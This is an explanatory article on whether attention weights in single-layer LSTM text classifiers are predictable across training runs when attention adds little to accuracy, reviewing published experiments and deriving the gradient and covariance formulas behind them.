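# Whether attention weights are predictable when attention has little effect on decisions

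## The question and the kind of model it is asked about

Attention is a component of neural networks that determines how much each part of an input contributes to the network's next computation. In a text classifier, a program that assigns a text one of a few labels, the attention layer computes a positive number, called the attention weight, for every position in the text. The weights across one text sum to 1. The classifier then averages the information from all positions, giving more influence to those with larger weights. The weights are easy to display as a heat map over the words, and people often read such maps as showing which words produced the label.

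Some text classifiers are almost as accurate when they weight every word equally as when they use attention. When they use attention, they compute weights for every text, but it is not obvious what determines those weights if the labels hardly depend on them.

A researcher could train a classifier twice to sort the same film reviews into positive and negative, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values. Both models might then label the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch" positive, an example from *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). Would they attend to the same words? One might put most of its weight on "brilliant" and the other on "performances", only because their seeds differed. Or both might put most of their weight on "brilliant", and someone who knew the training reviews could perhaps have predicted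 this without examining either model.

Most experiments on this question date from 2019 to 2022 and use small recurrent networks that read a text word by word and have a single attention layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, stack many attention layers, so each word has many attention weights instead of one. The recurrent classifier is simpler, and its last steps can be written as one short formula.

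### The standard classifier, step by step

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) described the architecture that Wiegreffe and Pinter rebuilt for their own tests. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) used a close variant, and the symbols below mostly follow its notation.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are roughly words. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (300 in Jain and Wallace's models) that represents the word. They started from existing embeddings for ordinary English and computed their own for hospital records, using the records themselves. At this stage, "moving" has the same embedding in every review, regardless of the surrounding words.

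The embeddings then go into an encoder, here a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) takes in one embedding at a time and updates a running vector after each, so the vector reflects the words so far. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their two vectors at each position. The joined vector at position l is the hidden state, h_l, which carries information about the word at that position and the words around it. For example, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine a vector at the word "movie" that derives 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". Saying that the model attends to a word is therefore shorthand for saying that it gives weight to the hidden state at that word's position.

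Next the attention layer computes one number for each position, the attention logit a_l:

a_l = v · tanh(Q h_l)

Training sets the values of the matrix Q and the vector v, and the layer applies the same Q and v at every position. Tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Snell and colleagues instead use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the rest of the computation is the same.

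Attention logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into attention weights:

α_l = exp(a_l) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The denominator sums over all positions k in the text, so the weights add up to 1. Only differences between logits affect the weights, since adding the same constant to every a_l leaves every α_l unchanged. A word's weight also depends on the number of words in the text. A word whose logit is 2 above all the others gets a weight of about 0.29 in a text of 19 words and about 0.04 in a text of 179. For this reason, Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, treat the weight as a word's relative importance within one text and the logit as its absolute importance. Two runs could agree closely on one of these quantities and less closely on the other.

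The classifier now forms the weighted sum of the hidden states, Σ α_l h_l, and passes it to the output layer. That layer multiplies the sum by a vector W, also set in training, and converts the result into a probability. Since multiplication by W distributes over the sum, W can go inside it:

p = σ(W · Σ α_l h_l) = σ(Σ α_l γ_l), with γ_l = W · h_l

The symbols in the final form are these:

- p is the probability that the classifier gives to the positive label. Above 0.5, the output is "positive".
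- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps 0 to exactly 0.5.
- Σ is the sum over all positions l in the text.
- α_l is the attention weight at position l.
- γ_l is the token logit at position l, the score that the output layer would give if the model attended to that position alone. Positive values favour the positive label, negative values the negative one.

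Sun and Lu derive the same expression and call γ_l the "polarity score" of a token. The expression is exact only because a single linear layer follows the weighted sum. Snell and colleagues also study translation models that have a further nonlinear layer after the weighted sum, and the output of those models does not split into one score per position.

A small example with invented numbers shows the two kinds of logit at work on a four-word text.

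| Word | Attention logit a | Attention weight α | Token logit γ | α × γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| truly | 1 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| moving | 2 | 0.61 | 3.0 | 1.83 |
| film | 0 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The last column sums to 2.12, and σ(2.12) is 0.89, so the classifier outputs "positive". The number inside σ is a weighted average of the token logits, so it stays between the smallest and largest γ whatever the weights are. All four token logits in this text are positive, so every possible set of attention weights gives the same label.

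Training adjusts Q, v, W and the encoder together and scores the model only on the label, with no marking of which words should get attention. Any pattern the attention weights acquire comes from how changes in them affect p during training.

### Contribution and predictability

The contribution of attention is how much the output or the accuracy changes when other weights, usually uniform ones, replace the learned weights. In the example, uniform weights of 0.25 turn the sum into 1.2 and the probability into 0.77. The probability changes by 0.12 but the label stays the same, so the size of the contribution depends on which one is measured. Researchers can also train a uniform baseline, in which every attention weight is fixed at 1 divided by the text length from the start, and compare its accuracy with that of the ordinary model.

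Predictability is how well one can predict the attention weights from something other than the trained attention layer, such as a second training run, a simpler model, or a table of how often each word occurs with each label. Seed stability is predictability from a second run that differs only in its random seed.

Attention's contribution is measured by comparing outputs, and its predictability by comparing weights. Suppose a second run of the invented classifier arrives at the same token logits but exchanges the attention logits of "truly" and "moving". The probability becomes 0.79, the label stays positive, and "truly" now has the most weight. If the second run had instead reproduced the first run's weights, the label would also have been positive. The contribution of attention in the first model is the same in either case. The formula allows both outcomes, and experiments are needed to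 find out which one real training produces.

### The claimed link and its denial

The claim at issue is that if attention contributes little to a classifier's decisions, its weights are unpredictable. Training shapes the weights only through their effect on the output. According to the argument, when that effect is slight, many different sets of weights perform about equally well, and the random starting values determine which set training produces.

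Someone who denies the link thinks that low contribution gives no good reason to expect arbitrary weights. The main argument for this view comes from Snell and colleagues' account of how attention develops. In that account, the classifier first learns which words go with which label while its attention weights are still nearly uniform. The weights then shift towards positions that already favour the correct label. The association between words and labels comes from the training texts, so it is the same for every seed. The weights could therefore follow that association even in a classifier that would have done nearly as well with a plain average.

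The denial allows that some classifiers have arbitrary weights, provided something other than low contribution explains it. The claim can be read as a strict implication or as a tendency. A single dataset where attention contributes negligibly but its weights agree well across runs would refute the strict implication. The tendency, that weights are less predictable the less attention contributes, could survive such an exception, and testing it requires a comparison across many datasets. Agreement also comes in degrees, since two runs may give the most weight to the same word in nearly every text and still rank the remaining words quite differently.

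### How the question arose

The question grew out of a dispute in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace challenged the common practice of treating them as explanations. They examined whether the weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether substituting very different weights changes a trained model's prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, examined how well the weights indicate which inputs matter to a model. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that substituted weights bypass the layer that would have had to compute them. They also pointed out that judging whether an alternative set of weights is unusual requires knowing how much weights vary between ordinary training runs. Their reply therefore included a comparison with uniform weights, which measures contribution, and a comparison of eight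 models trained from different seeds, which measures seed stability. The two tests had separate purposes, and whether the result of one predicts the result of the other is a further question.

### The datasets

The experiments repeatedly use six English-language tasks, each with two labels. Jain and Wallace assembled them in this form, and Wiegreffe and Pinter reused their versions. The lengths in the table are averages in tokens.

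| Dataset | Task | Length | Training texts per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Negative or positive sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 19 | 3,034 / 3,321 |
| IMDb | Negative or positive sentiment of a whole film review | 179 | 12,500 / 12,500 |
| AG News | World news or business news | 36 | 30,000 / 30,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online discussion post about baseball or hockey | 115 | 716 / 710 |
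| Diabetes | Hospital discharge summary without or with a diabetes code | 1,858 | 6,381 / 1,353 |
| Anemia | Discharge summary of a patient with acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 | 1,847 / 3,251 |

SST is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. It contains 11,855 sentences, and human judges rated the sentiment of every phrase in them. The two-label version drops the neutral sentences. AG News and 20 Newsgroups have more than two topics, and the experiments keep one pair from each. The two medical tasks use MIMIC-III, a database of patients in the critical care units of a large hospital, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released to researchers in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*.

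The tasks differ in ways that bear on attention. Uniform attention gives each word a weight of about 0.05 in an average SST sentence and less than 0.0005 in an average Anemia summary, so a plain average dilutes a single informative word far more in the hospital records. The Diabetes task is also imbalanced, since fewer than one in five training summaries carry the code. Assigning its positive label requires finding a sign of one illness somewhere in a long document, whereas film reviewers usually express their verdict several times.

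Figures for a dataset of the same name can differ between papers because research groups filter and split the texts differently. Snell and colleagues report a median of 183 tokens for their 20 Newsgroups training texts, while Jain and Wallace report an average of 115. Snell and colleagues also leave out the hospital records and add Amazon product reviews (median 71 tokens) and Yelp business reviews (median 74 tokens).

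## How the contribution of attention to a decision is measured

Researchers can measure the contribution of attention by its effect on the classifier's accuracy on a test set, on the label it gives each text, or on the probability it assigns to that label. Attention can have little effect on one of these and a large effect on another.

### Accuracy, labels and probabilities

Labels can change without changing accuracy. Suppose replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones changes the predicted labels of 100 out of 1,000 test reviews. If 50 labels go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, even though the learned weights determined the labels of 10% of the reviews.

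In the invented four-word example, uniform weights changed the probability but not the label. In a text near the boundary, a much smaller change, from 0.51 to 0.49, is enough to change the label. If many texts lie near the boundary, many labels can therefore change even when the average change in probability is low.

The probability also barely shows changes in confident predictions, because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. If the sum inside it falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982, whereas a fall from 1 to −1 takes it from 0.73 to 0.27. Trained classifiers are often very confident. The model that Wiegreffe and Pinter used for their "brilliant and moving performances" example gave the positive label a probability above 0.998.

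### The gap between learned and uniform weights in a trained model

For the standard classifier, the effect of the learned weights on the sum inside σ has an exact formula. Keep the trained hidden states and the output vector W as they are, and replace every α_l with 1/L, where L is the number of positions in the text. The difference between the old sum and the new one is

Σ α_l γ_l − Σ (1/L) γ_l = Σ (α_l − 1/L) γ_l

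The weights sum to 1, so their mean is 1/L and the differences α_l − 1/L add up to zero. Subtracting the mean token logit, γ̄, from every γ_l therefore leaves the result unchanged:

Σ (α_l − 1/L) γ_l = Σ (α_l − 1/L)(γ_l − γ̄) = L · Cov(α, γ)

Cov(α, γ) is the covariance of the weights and the token logits across the positions of one text. It is positive when larger weights tend to fall on larger token logits. In the four-word example, the weighted sum is 2.12 and the plain average is 1.2. The gap is 0.92, which is four times the covariance, 0.23.

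A covariance is the product of a correlation r and two standard deviations, so the gap is also

r × (L · sd(α)) × sd(γ)

In the example these factors are 0.99, 0.86 and 1.08. The gap vanishes if any one of them is zero:

- L · sd(α) is zero if the learned weights are themselves uniform. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) describes such a case in a transformer trained on transitive inference (concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C). Across 1,000 examples the distance between its attention weights and uniform ones was very close to zero.
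- sd(γ) is zero if all token logits are equal. The output is then the same under every possible set of weights.
- r is zero if the weights vary and the token logits vary, but the two are unrelated. A plain average then gives the same sum as the learned weights, although other weights, such as a full weight of 1 on the most negative word, would give a different one.

The weights can take any values without changing the label only when the token logits are equal. In the other two cases, a comparison with uniform weights shows no contribution, but some other set of weights could change the label. The transitive inference model is an extreme example, since the paper's analysis of the task had shown that uniform weights were favourable. Its weights contribute nothing beyond a plain average, and theory predicted them correctly.

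The formula also implies that uniform weights reverse the label only if the plain average γ̄ and the weighted average have opposite signs. In a film review where most of the words lean the same way, this will be rare even if the gap is large.

### Retraining with uniform weights

The uniform baseline is a different test, because its encoder and output layer can adjust to the plain average during training. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared its F1 score on the positive label with the ordinary model's. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts the model labels positive that really are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that the model finds). It is a better measure than accuracy for Diabetes, where a model that never assigned the code would be right on 80% of the test summaries but have an F1 of zero.

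| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention offers little or no improvement on the last three tasks. They dropped the two news datasets from their later experiments, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case.

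The smaller differences are hard to tell from noise, because the table has one figure per model and no error ranges. Jain and Wallace's F1 scores for the same kind of attention model on the same data differ from these by up to about 0.02, which is more than the effect of attention on SST and about the same as its effect on IMDb. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 texts, so a difference of 0.008 there is about three texts. Learned weights did better on all six tasks, so the effect is probably real, but it is clearly larger than the variation between research groups only on the two hospital tasks.

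The ordinary model's weights can affect its decisions even when this test shows a small difference, because a model trained with uniform weights can compensate in two ways. First, each position adds γ_l / L to the sum, and training can make γ_l large at informative words and close to zero elsewhere, which has much the same effect as attention. Second, a recurrent encoder can carry evidence along the text, so that many hidden states favour the correct label, not only the one at the word that supplied the evidence. Both get harder as texts get longer. Every entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, which limits how far a single position can stand out against 1,857 others. This may be why the long hospital records lose the most.

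Wiegreffe and Pinter's results for a simpler network give some idea of how much the LSTM compensates for uniform attention weights. The simpler network passes each word's embedding through one hidden layer, so no position carries information about its neighbours. On Diabetes, its F1 was 0.699 with learned weights and 0.404 with uniform ones, a loss of 0.295 compared with the LSTM's 0.069. It lost 0.047 on Anemia, 0.025 on IMDb and 0.005 on SST, all within about 0.01 of the LSTM's losses. A plain average of separate words is nearly sufficient for film reviews, so the encoder has little to compensate for on those tasks.

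### Shuffling the weights of a trained model

For each test text, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the learned attention weights 100 times, and computed the total variation distance between each new output and the original. With two labels, this distance is the absolute change in p. They then plotted the median of the 100 changes against the largest attention weight in the text.

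In many texts the median change was small even though one position had a very large weight. One negative film review had a p of 0.01, and its heat map highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed p by a median of 0.006. This change is small partly because the sigmoid is nearly flat when p is close to 0. At p = 0.01, a rise of 0.006 corresponds to a change of about 0.5 in the underlying sum. But the sum was about −4.6, so a change of that size could not alter the label.

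The positive Diabetes summaries were an exception, since shuffling the attention weights changed their outputs a great deal. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are highly reliable signs of the diagnosis, and that its predicted probability drops if those words lose attention weight.

Like substituting uniform weights, shuffling removes the covariance between weights and token logits, but it also adds some noise. Over all possible shuffles, each position receives an average weight of 1/L, so the average sum is γ̄, the same as under uniform weights. The sum for a single shuffle varies around γ̄ with a standard deviation of L · sd(α) · sd(γ) / √(L − 1), which is 0.54 in the four-word example. In a long text this variation is small unless a few positions hold most of the weight.

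### The same classifiers under both tests

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, applied both kinds of test to one set of classifiers. They made the weights uniform, either throughout training and testing or only at test time, and also shuffled the learned weights at test time. The Yelp task here is to predict a review's rating, which is harder than classifying the review as positive or negative. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

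| Dataset | Accuracy, learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |

On IMDb and Yelp, the two tests give very different results. Classifiers trained with uniform weights lose less than one point, but classifiers trained with attention lose more than six if uniform weights replace the learned ones afterwards. Vashishth and colleagues explain that a model is more robust to altered weights if it was trained with them. Even when they drew each weight at random and rescaled the weights to sum to 1, in both training and testing, the loss was 0.6 points on IMDb and zero on AG News.

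The IMDb task hardly needs learned attention, but a classifier trained with learned attention does depend on the weights. Both facts describe the contribution of attention, but the argument that the weights are arbitrary depends on how much they affect the model's output during training. A uniform baseline that performs almost as well does not show that this effect was small. A drop in performance when the weights are changed at test time is also an imperfect measure, because the rest of the network did not adapt to the new weights.

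The 5.1-point loss of accuracy on IMDb is compatible with Jain and Wallace's small median changes. The loss means that shuffling changed the labels of at least one review in twenty, but those reviews may have been near the decision boundary, while most others kept nearly the same probability. For SST and AG News, attention contributes little to accuracy on either test.

### Erasing the highest weights

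Shuffling changes all the weights at once. In *Is Attention Interpretable*, Serrano and Smith instead removed individual weights to test whether the highest ones matter most. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of hidden states would shrink in a way that did not occur in training.

For the standard classifier the effect of such an erasure also has a short formula. If S is the original sum, removing position m changes it by

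α_m / (1 − α_m) × (S − γ_m)

A large weight makes the first factor large. But if the token logit at m is close to the weighted average of the whole text, the second factor is close to zero and the erasure changes little. Removing "moving", which has 61% of the attention in the four-word example, lowers the probability from 0.89 to 0.68, and the label is still positive.

Serrano and Smith's tasks have more labels than the six standard tasks: ten question topics in Yahoo Answers, ten ratings in their version of IMDb, and five ratings each in Amazon and Yelp. Their main model applies attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences of the document. They tested the attention over sentences by comparing the effect of erasing the sentence with the highest weight to that of erasing another sentence at random. The percentages below are sums over the categories in *Is Attention Interpretable?*

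| Dataset | Average sentences per text | Label changes after erasing the highest weight | Label changes after erasing a random other weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb (ten ratings) | 16.2 | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the label two to five times as often as removing a random one, so the weights carry information about importance. Yet the label stayed the same in at least 85% of texts, even in Amazon reviews of about four sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is spread across the document, so any one of several sentences would be enough to determine the label.

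They then erased weights cumulatively, starting with the highest, until the label changed. This took fewer erasures than a random order, but often more than an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In models with a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer over all the words, the label often changed only after a large share of the weights had been erased. On several datasets, the median text lost nearly all of them. These figures exclude texts whose label never changed, even when every weight was erased.

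The number of erasures needed to change a label depended heavily on the encoder. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which each hidden state covers only a few neighbouring words, labels changed after far fewer erasures. With no encoder, they changed after even fewer. Serrano and Smith take these results as support for the hypothesis that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states. If it does, removing the hidden state at an informative word leaves evidence from that word in other hidden states. Leaving out the encoder reduced accuracy only modestly on Yahoo Answers, from 75.5% to 72.3% for the single-layer model.

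### Inference, translation and attention as a gate

All the results so far come from tasks with one input text. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention contributes little in these tasks because of the kind of task they are, and compared them with two other kinds. One is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The other is translation, in which the model uses attention over the source sentence each time it produces a word.

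Losses were far larger on tasks with two texts and on translation than on single texts. On SNLI, a standard inference dataset, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9% when the model was trained with uniform attention weights. On Multi30k, an English–German translation dataset, the translation score fell from 31.3 to 20.9 when the weights were uniform in both training and testing, and to 1.9 when they were uniform only in testing. Vashishth and colleagues report that models retrained with uniform weights had an average relative loss of 49.5% on tasks with two texts and 51.2% on translation. They report 0.1% for single texts, but their own results show an average loss of about half a point, or 0.6%.

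The SNLI comparison does not show how much the model gains from attending to some words more than others. In the inference model, the second sentence influences the output only through the attention weights over the first, so fixing the weights removes the second sentence from the model. The resulting accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would achieve, and the loss shows only that judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both. The translation result does not have this problem, because the translation model still receives the words it has already produced and the average of the source sentence. A loss of a third of the score under retraining is good evidence that attention does something in translation that the rest of the network cannot replace.

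Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by treating attention over a single text as a gate. A gating unit multiplies a signal by a number that the network computes from the same input:

output = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here X is the input, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ turns the scores g(X) into gate values. If f leaves the hidden states unchanged, g computes the attention logits, and softmax replaces σ, the result is the standard attention layer. In natural language inference and translation, the logits also depend on a second text or on the state of the translation so far, so this reduction fails. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that weights over a single text "cannot be interpreted as attention" and do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

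The reduction is correct except that softmax makes each gate value depend on all the other positions. But the reduction alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because networks can depend heavily on their gates. An LSTM is built from them, and the trained IMDb classifier lost six points when its gate became uniform. The account does explain why performance drops so little after retraining. A position's attention logit depends only on its hidden state, and the encoder that produces the hidden state can learn to scale it up or down directly. In an inference task, an encoder that reads one text without the other cannot do this, because it does not have the information to determine which words the other text will make important.

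### Similar hidden states and conicity

A small spread in the token logits closes the gap whatever the weights are, and LSTM encoders tend to produce hidden states that resemble one another. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the resemblance with a quantity called conicity. It is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean hidden state of the text, h̄:

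conicity = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l, h̄)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. High conicity means the hidden states lie in a cone around their mean. Any weighted average of them lies in that cone too, so very different attention weights can produce similar averages and outputs.

Even unrelated vectors have some conicity, because each of them is part of the mean. For L perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is 1/√L, or 0.23 for 19 words. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also computed the conicity of vectors with random directions. Across their classification, inference and question-answering datasets, the conicity of the LSTM's hidden states was between 0.43 and 0.77, always well above that of the random vectors.

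They then trained two kinds of LSTM to have more varied hidden states. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary architecture but is trained with a penalty on conicity, weighted 0.5 for the classification tasks. The table compares the Diversity LSTM with an ordinary LSTM and with a network that has attention but no information about neighbouring words. Accuracies are percentages.

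| Dataset | Conicity, random directions | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, Diversity | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Diversity | Accuracy, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 |
| IMDb | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.73 | 92.90 | 87.88 |
| Anemia | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 88.54 | 90.09 | 88.27 |
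| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.31 | 91.99 | 85.39 |

Conicity fell by at least 70% in every case, and accuracy changed by less than two points on these tasks, but the attention weights affected the output much more. In the ordinary LSTM, shuffling the weights changed the output little on several datasets, and when hidden states were erased in order from the highest weight down, the label often changed only after a large share of them were gone. In the Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs, shuffling changed the output significantly, and labels changed after far fewer erasures. The influence of attention weights on the output therefore depends on how the encoder spreads information over the positions as well as on the task, and it can differ widely between two classifiers of similar accuracy.

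Training for diversity also reduced the attention given to punctuation. On Yelp, the ordinary model gave punctuation 28.6% of its attention, and the Diversity LSTM gave it 3.1%. Punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens, and weights scattered at random would have given it about that share, so the ordinary model's weights followed some pattern. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that a hidden state at a punctuation mark may summarize the surrounding text. These figures don't show whether the pattern would recur if the model were trained again with a different random seed.

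Conicity only indirectly measures what makes the gap small. A conicity of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees from the mean, so the hidden states are similar but far from identical. More importantly, the part that all hidden states share does not affect the gap. If each hidden state is written as h_l = h̄ + d_l, its token logit deviates from the average by γ_l − γ̄ = W · d_l. A large h̄ raises conicity without changing this deviation. Hidden states could therefore lie in a narrow cone and still differ along W, or point in many directions and have equal token logits.

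The shuffling and erasure experiments make it likely that varied hidden states produce more varied token logits in practice, but they do not isolate the cause, because training for diversity changes the whole encoder. On SST and IMDb, the Diversity LSTM was about as accurate as the network without context, which suggests that its hidden states had lost much of the information the ordinary LSTM adds from neighbouring words. Its weights may matter more on those tasks because each hidden state mostly represents its own word. On Yelp, Amazon and Diabetes, it scored at least 2.5 points higher than the network without context, so its encoder kept useful context there, yet the weights still gained influence.

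## Why weights that have little effect might be arbitrary

The case for the link between low contribution and unpredictable weights starts from how training works. Training computes a loss, a number that measures how far the predicted probability is from the correct label, and repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower it. The argument has three premises:

1. Training changes the attention weights only in ways that lower the loss.
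2. If attention has little effect on a classifier's decisions, the loss hardly depends on the weights.
3. Where the loss does not depend on the weights, the random seed settles them, through the network's starting values and the order of the training texts.

If all three hold, weights with little effect differ from one training run to the next, and nobody could predict them from the training texts.

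The second premise has some support. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a great many sets of weights can combine the 179 token logits of an average IMDb review into the same sum. Vashishth and colleagues' networks also lost little accuracy when they used random weights throughout training and testing.

Both observations concern how well a network can perform with other weights, but ordinary training might still push the weights in a particular direction. Whether it does depends on the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes when one quantity in the network changes slightly and the others stay the same.

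### The gradient on an attention logit

Let z be the sum inside σ, Σ α_k γ_k, and let y be 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The loss is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The derivative of this loss with respect to z is p − y.

Raising the attention logit a_l raises the weight α_l and lowers every other weight, at rates given by the derivatives of the softmax function:

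∂α_l/∂a_l = α_l (1 − α_l), and ∂α_k/∂a_l = −α_k α_l for every other position k

Multiplying each by its token logit and adding them up gives the effect on z:

∂z/∂a_l = α_l γ_l − α_l Σ α_k γ_k = α_l (γ_l − z)

The gradient of the loss is the product of the two rates:

∂loss/∂a_l = (p − y) · α_l · (γ_l − z)

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the general form of this expression for a transformer attention head. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) uses the same softmax derivative for a binary classifier. The same three factors appear in Sun and Lu's analysis of text classifiers.

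Gradient descent moves each quantity against its gradient. In the invented text "a truly moving film", with a positive label, the gradient is −0.057 for "moving" and +0.027 for "truly", so training raises the attention logit of "moving" and lowers that of "truly". Training raises a word's attention logit only when the word is better evidence for the correct label than the current weighted average. The word "truly" also favours the correct label, but its token logit of 1.0 is below the average of 2.12, so moving attention away from it raises p.

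The gradient vanishes if any of its three factors is zero:

- p − y is close to zero when the classifier is already right and confident. At z = 6 and y = 1 it is −0.0025.
- γ_l − z is zero at every position when all token logits are equal.
- α_l is close to zero when a word has almost no attention. Such a word recovers slowly even if it would be useful. If one word has nearly all the attention, z is close to that word's token logit, so its own gradient vanishes too.

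*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the resulting slowdown in experiments on synthetic data. The weight on the selected token approached 1 more slowly with ordinary gradient descent than with a method that rescales every step to the same length.

### Flat and redundant token logits

Two more invented texts of four words, both with a positive label, show what a missing gradient leaves open.

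In the first, all four token logits are 2, so every set of weights gives z = 2 and p = 0.88. The prediction could still improve, since p − y is −0.12, but not by changing attention. The gradient is therefore zero at every position, and this text gives no reason to change the attention layer's initial weights, whatever they are. Recurrent encoders can come close to this case because they tend to produce similar hidden states.

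In the second, the token logits are (3, 3, 0, 0), so the first two words are redundant. Uniform weights give z = 1.5 and p = 0.82. The gradient is then −0.07 for each of the first two words and +0.07 for each of the others, so training moves attention towards the first two. But any split of attention between those two words, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), gives z = 3 and p = 0.95, so training doesn't determine the split. Tarzanagh and colleagues' theory also allows for more than one best token to attend to, when several share the highest score.

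The starting values can strongly affect the split, because the gradient is proportional to α_l. Suppose the first word starts with an attention logit of 0.1 and the other three with 0, giving the pair weights of 0.27 and 0.24. If the token logits stay fixed and each attention logit follows its own gradient in small steps, then by the time the pair has 99% of the attention, the first word has 0.70 and the second 0.29. These weights would be swapped if the second word had started with the extra 0.1 instead.

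In real training the token logits change too, which can widen the difference. The update to a hidden state is also proportional to its attention weight, so the token logit of the word with more attention grows faster, which breaks the tie in its favour. Agarwal and colleagues describe this feedback loop in transformers, in which attention moves towards useful positions and those positions become more useful to whatever attends to them.

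Attention raises p from 0.82 to 0.95 in the redundant text. But the division of attention between two equally good words is arbitrary, and a comparison with uniform weights would not reveal this.

However, a classifier does not set attention weights separately for each text, because it uses the same Q and v for all of them. Say the two words with token logits of 3 are "brilliant" and "moving". Training on a review that contains only one of them raises that word's attention logit. If "brilliant" appears without "moving" more often than the reverse, its logit may be raised more often, whatever the seed. The rest of the training set can therefore determine a split that one text leaves undetermined. The split would stay undetermined only if the two words were interchangeable across most of the texts in which they occur.

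### Predictable values and predictable rankings

If the token logits are flat in every text and the attention layer gets no gradient, its weights stay near their starting values. They are then a product of chance, but still predictable, because attention layers usually start out close to uniform.

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves a version of this for a layer that computes attention logits directly from randomly initialised word embeddings. If the embeddings have d entries and d is large enough, then with high probability every starting weight in a text of T words differs from 1/T by at most a fraction 4/d^(1/4) of 1/T. This bound is loose, at 13% even for a million entries, because it has to cover the most extreme word in the vocabulary. A typical word's weight is much closer to 1/T. For example, two random vectors of length 1 with 300 entries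 typically have a dot product of about 0.06 in size, and an attention logit of 0.06 changes a weight by about 6%.

Someone who knew only a text's length could therefore predict all its weights to within a few percent. Two such runs would also be almost identical by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a common measure of the distance between two attention distributions. JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.693 for distributions with no overlap, and independent deviations of 6% in each run give a JSD of about 0.001. Yet the word with the highest weight in one run would be no more likely than any other to have the highest weight in the next.

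The values of attention weights can be predictable even when their ranking is not. In an attention layer without a gradient, one can predict roughly how large each weight will be, but not which words will have more weight than others. Anyone who uses a heat map to find the most important word is relying on the ranking.

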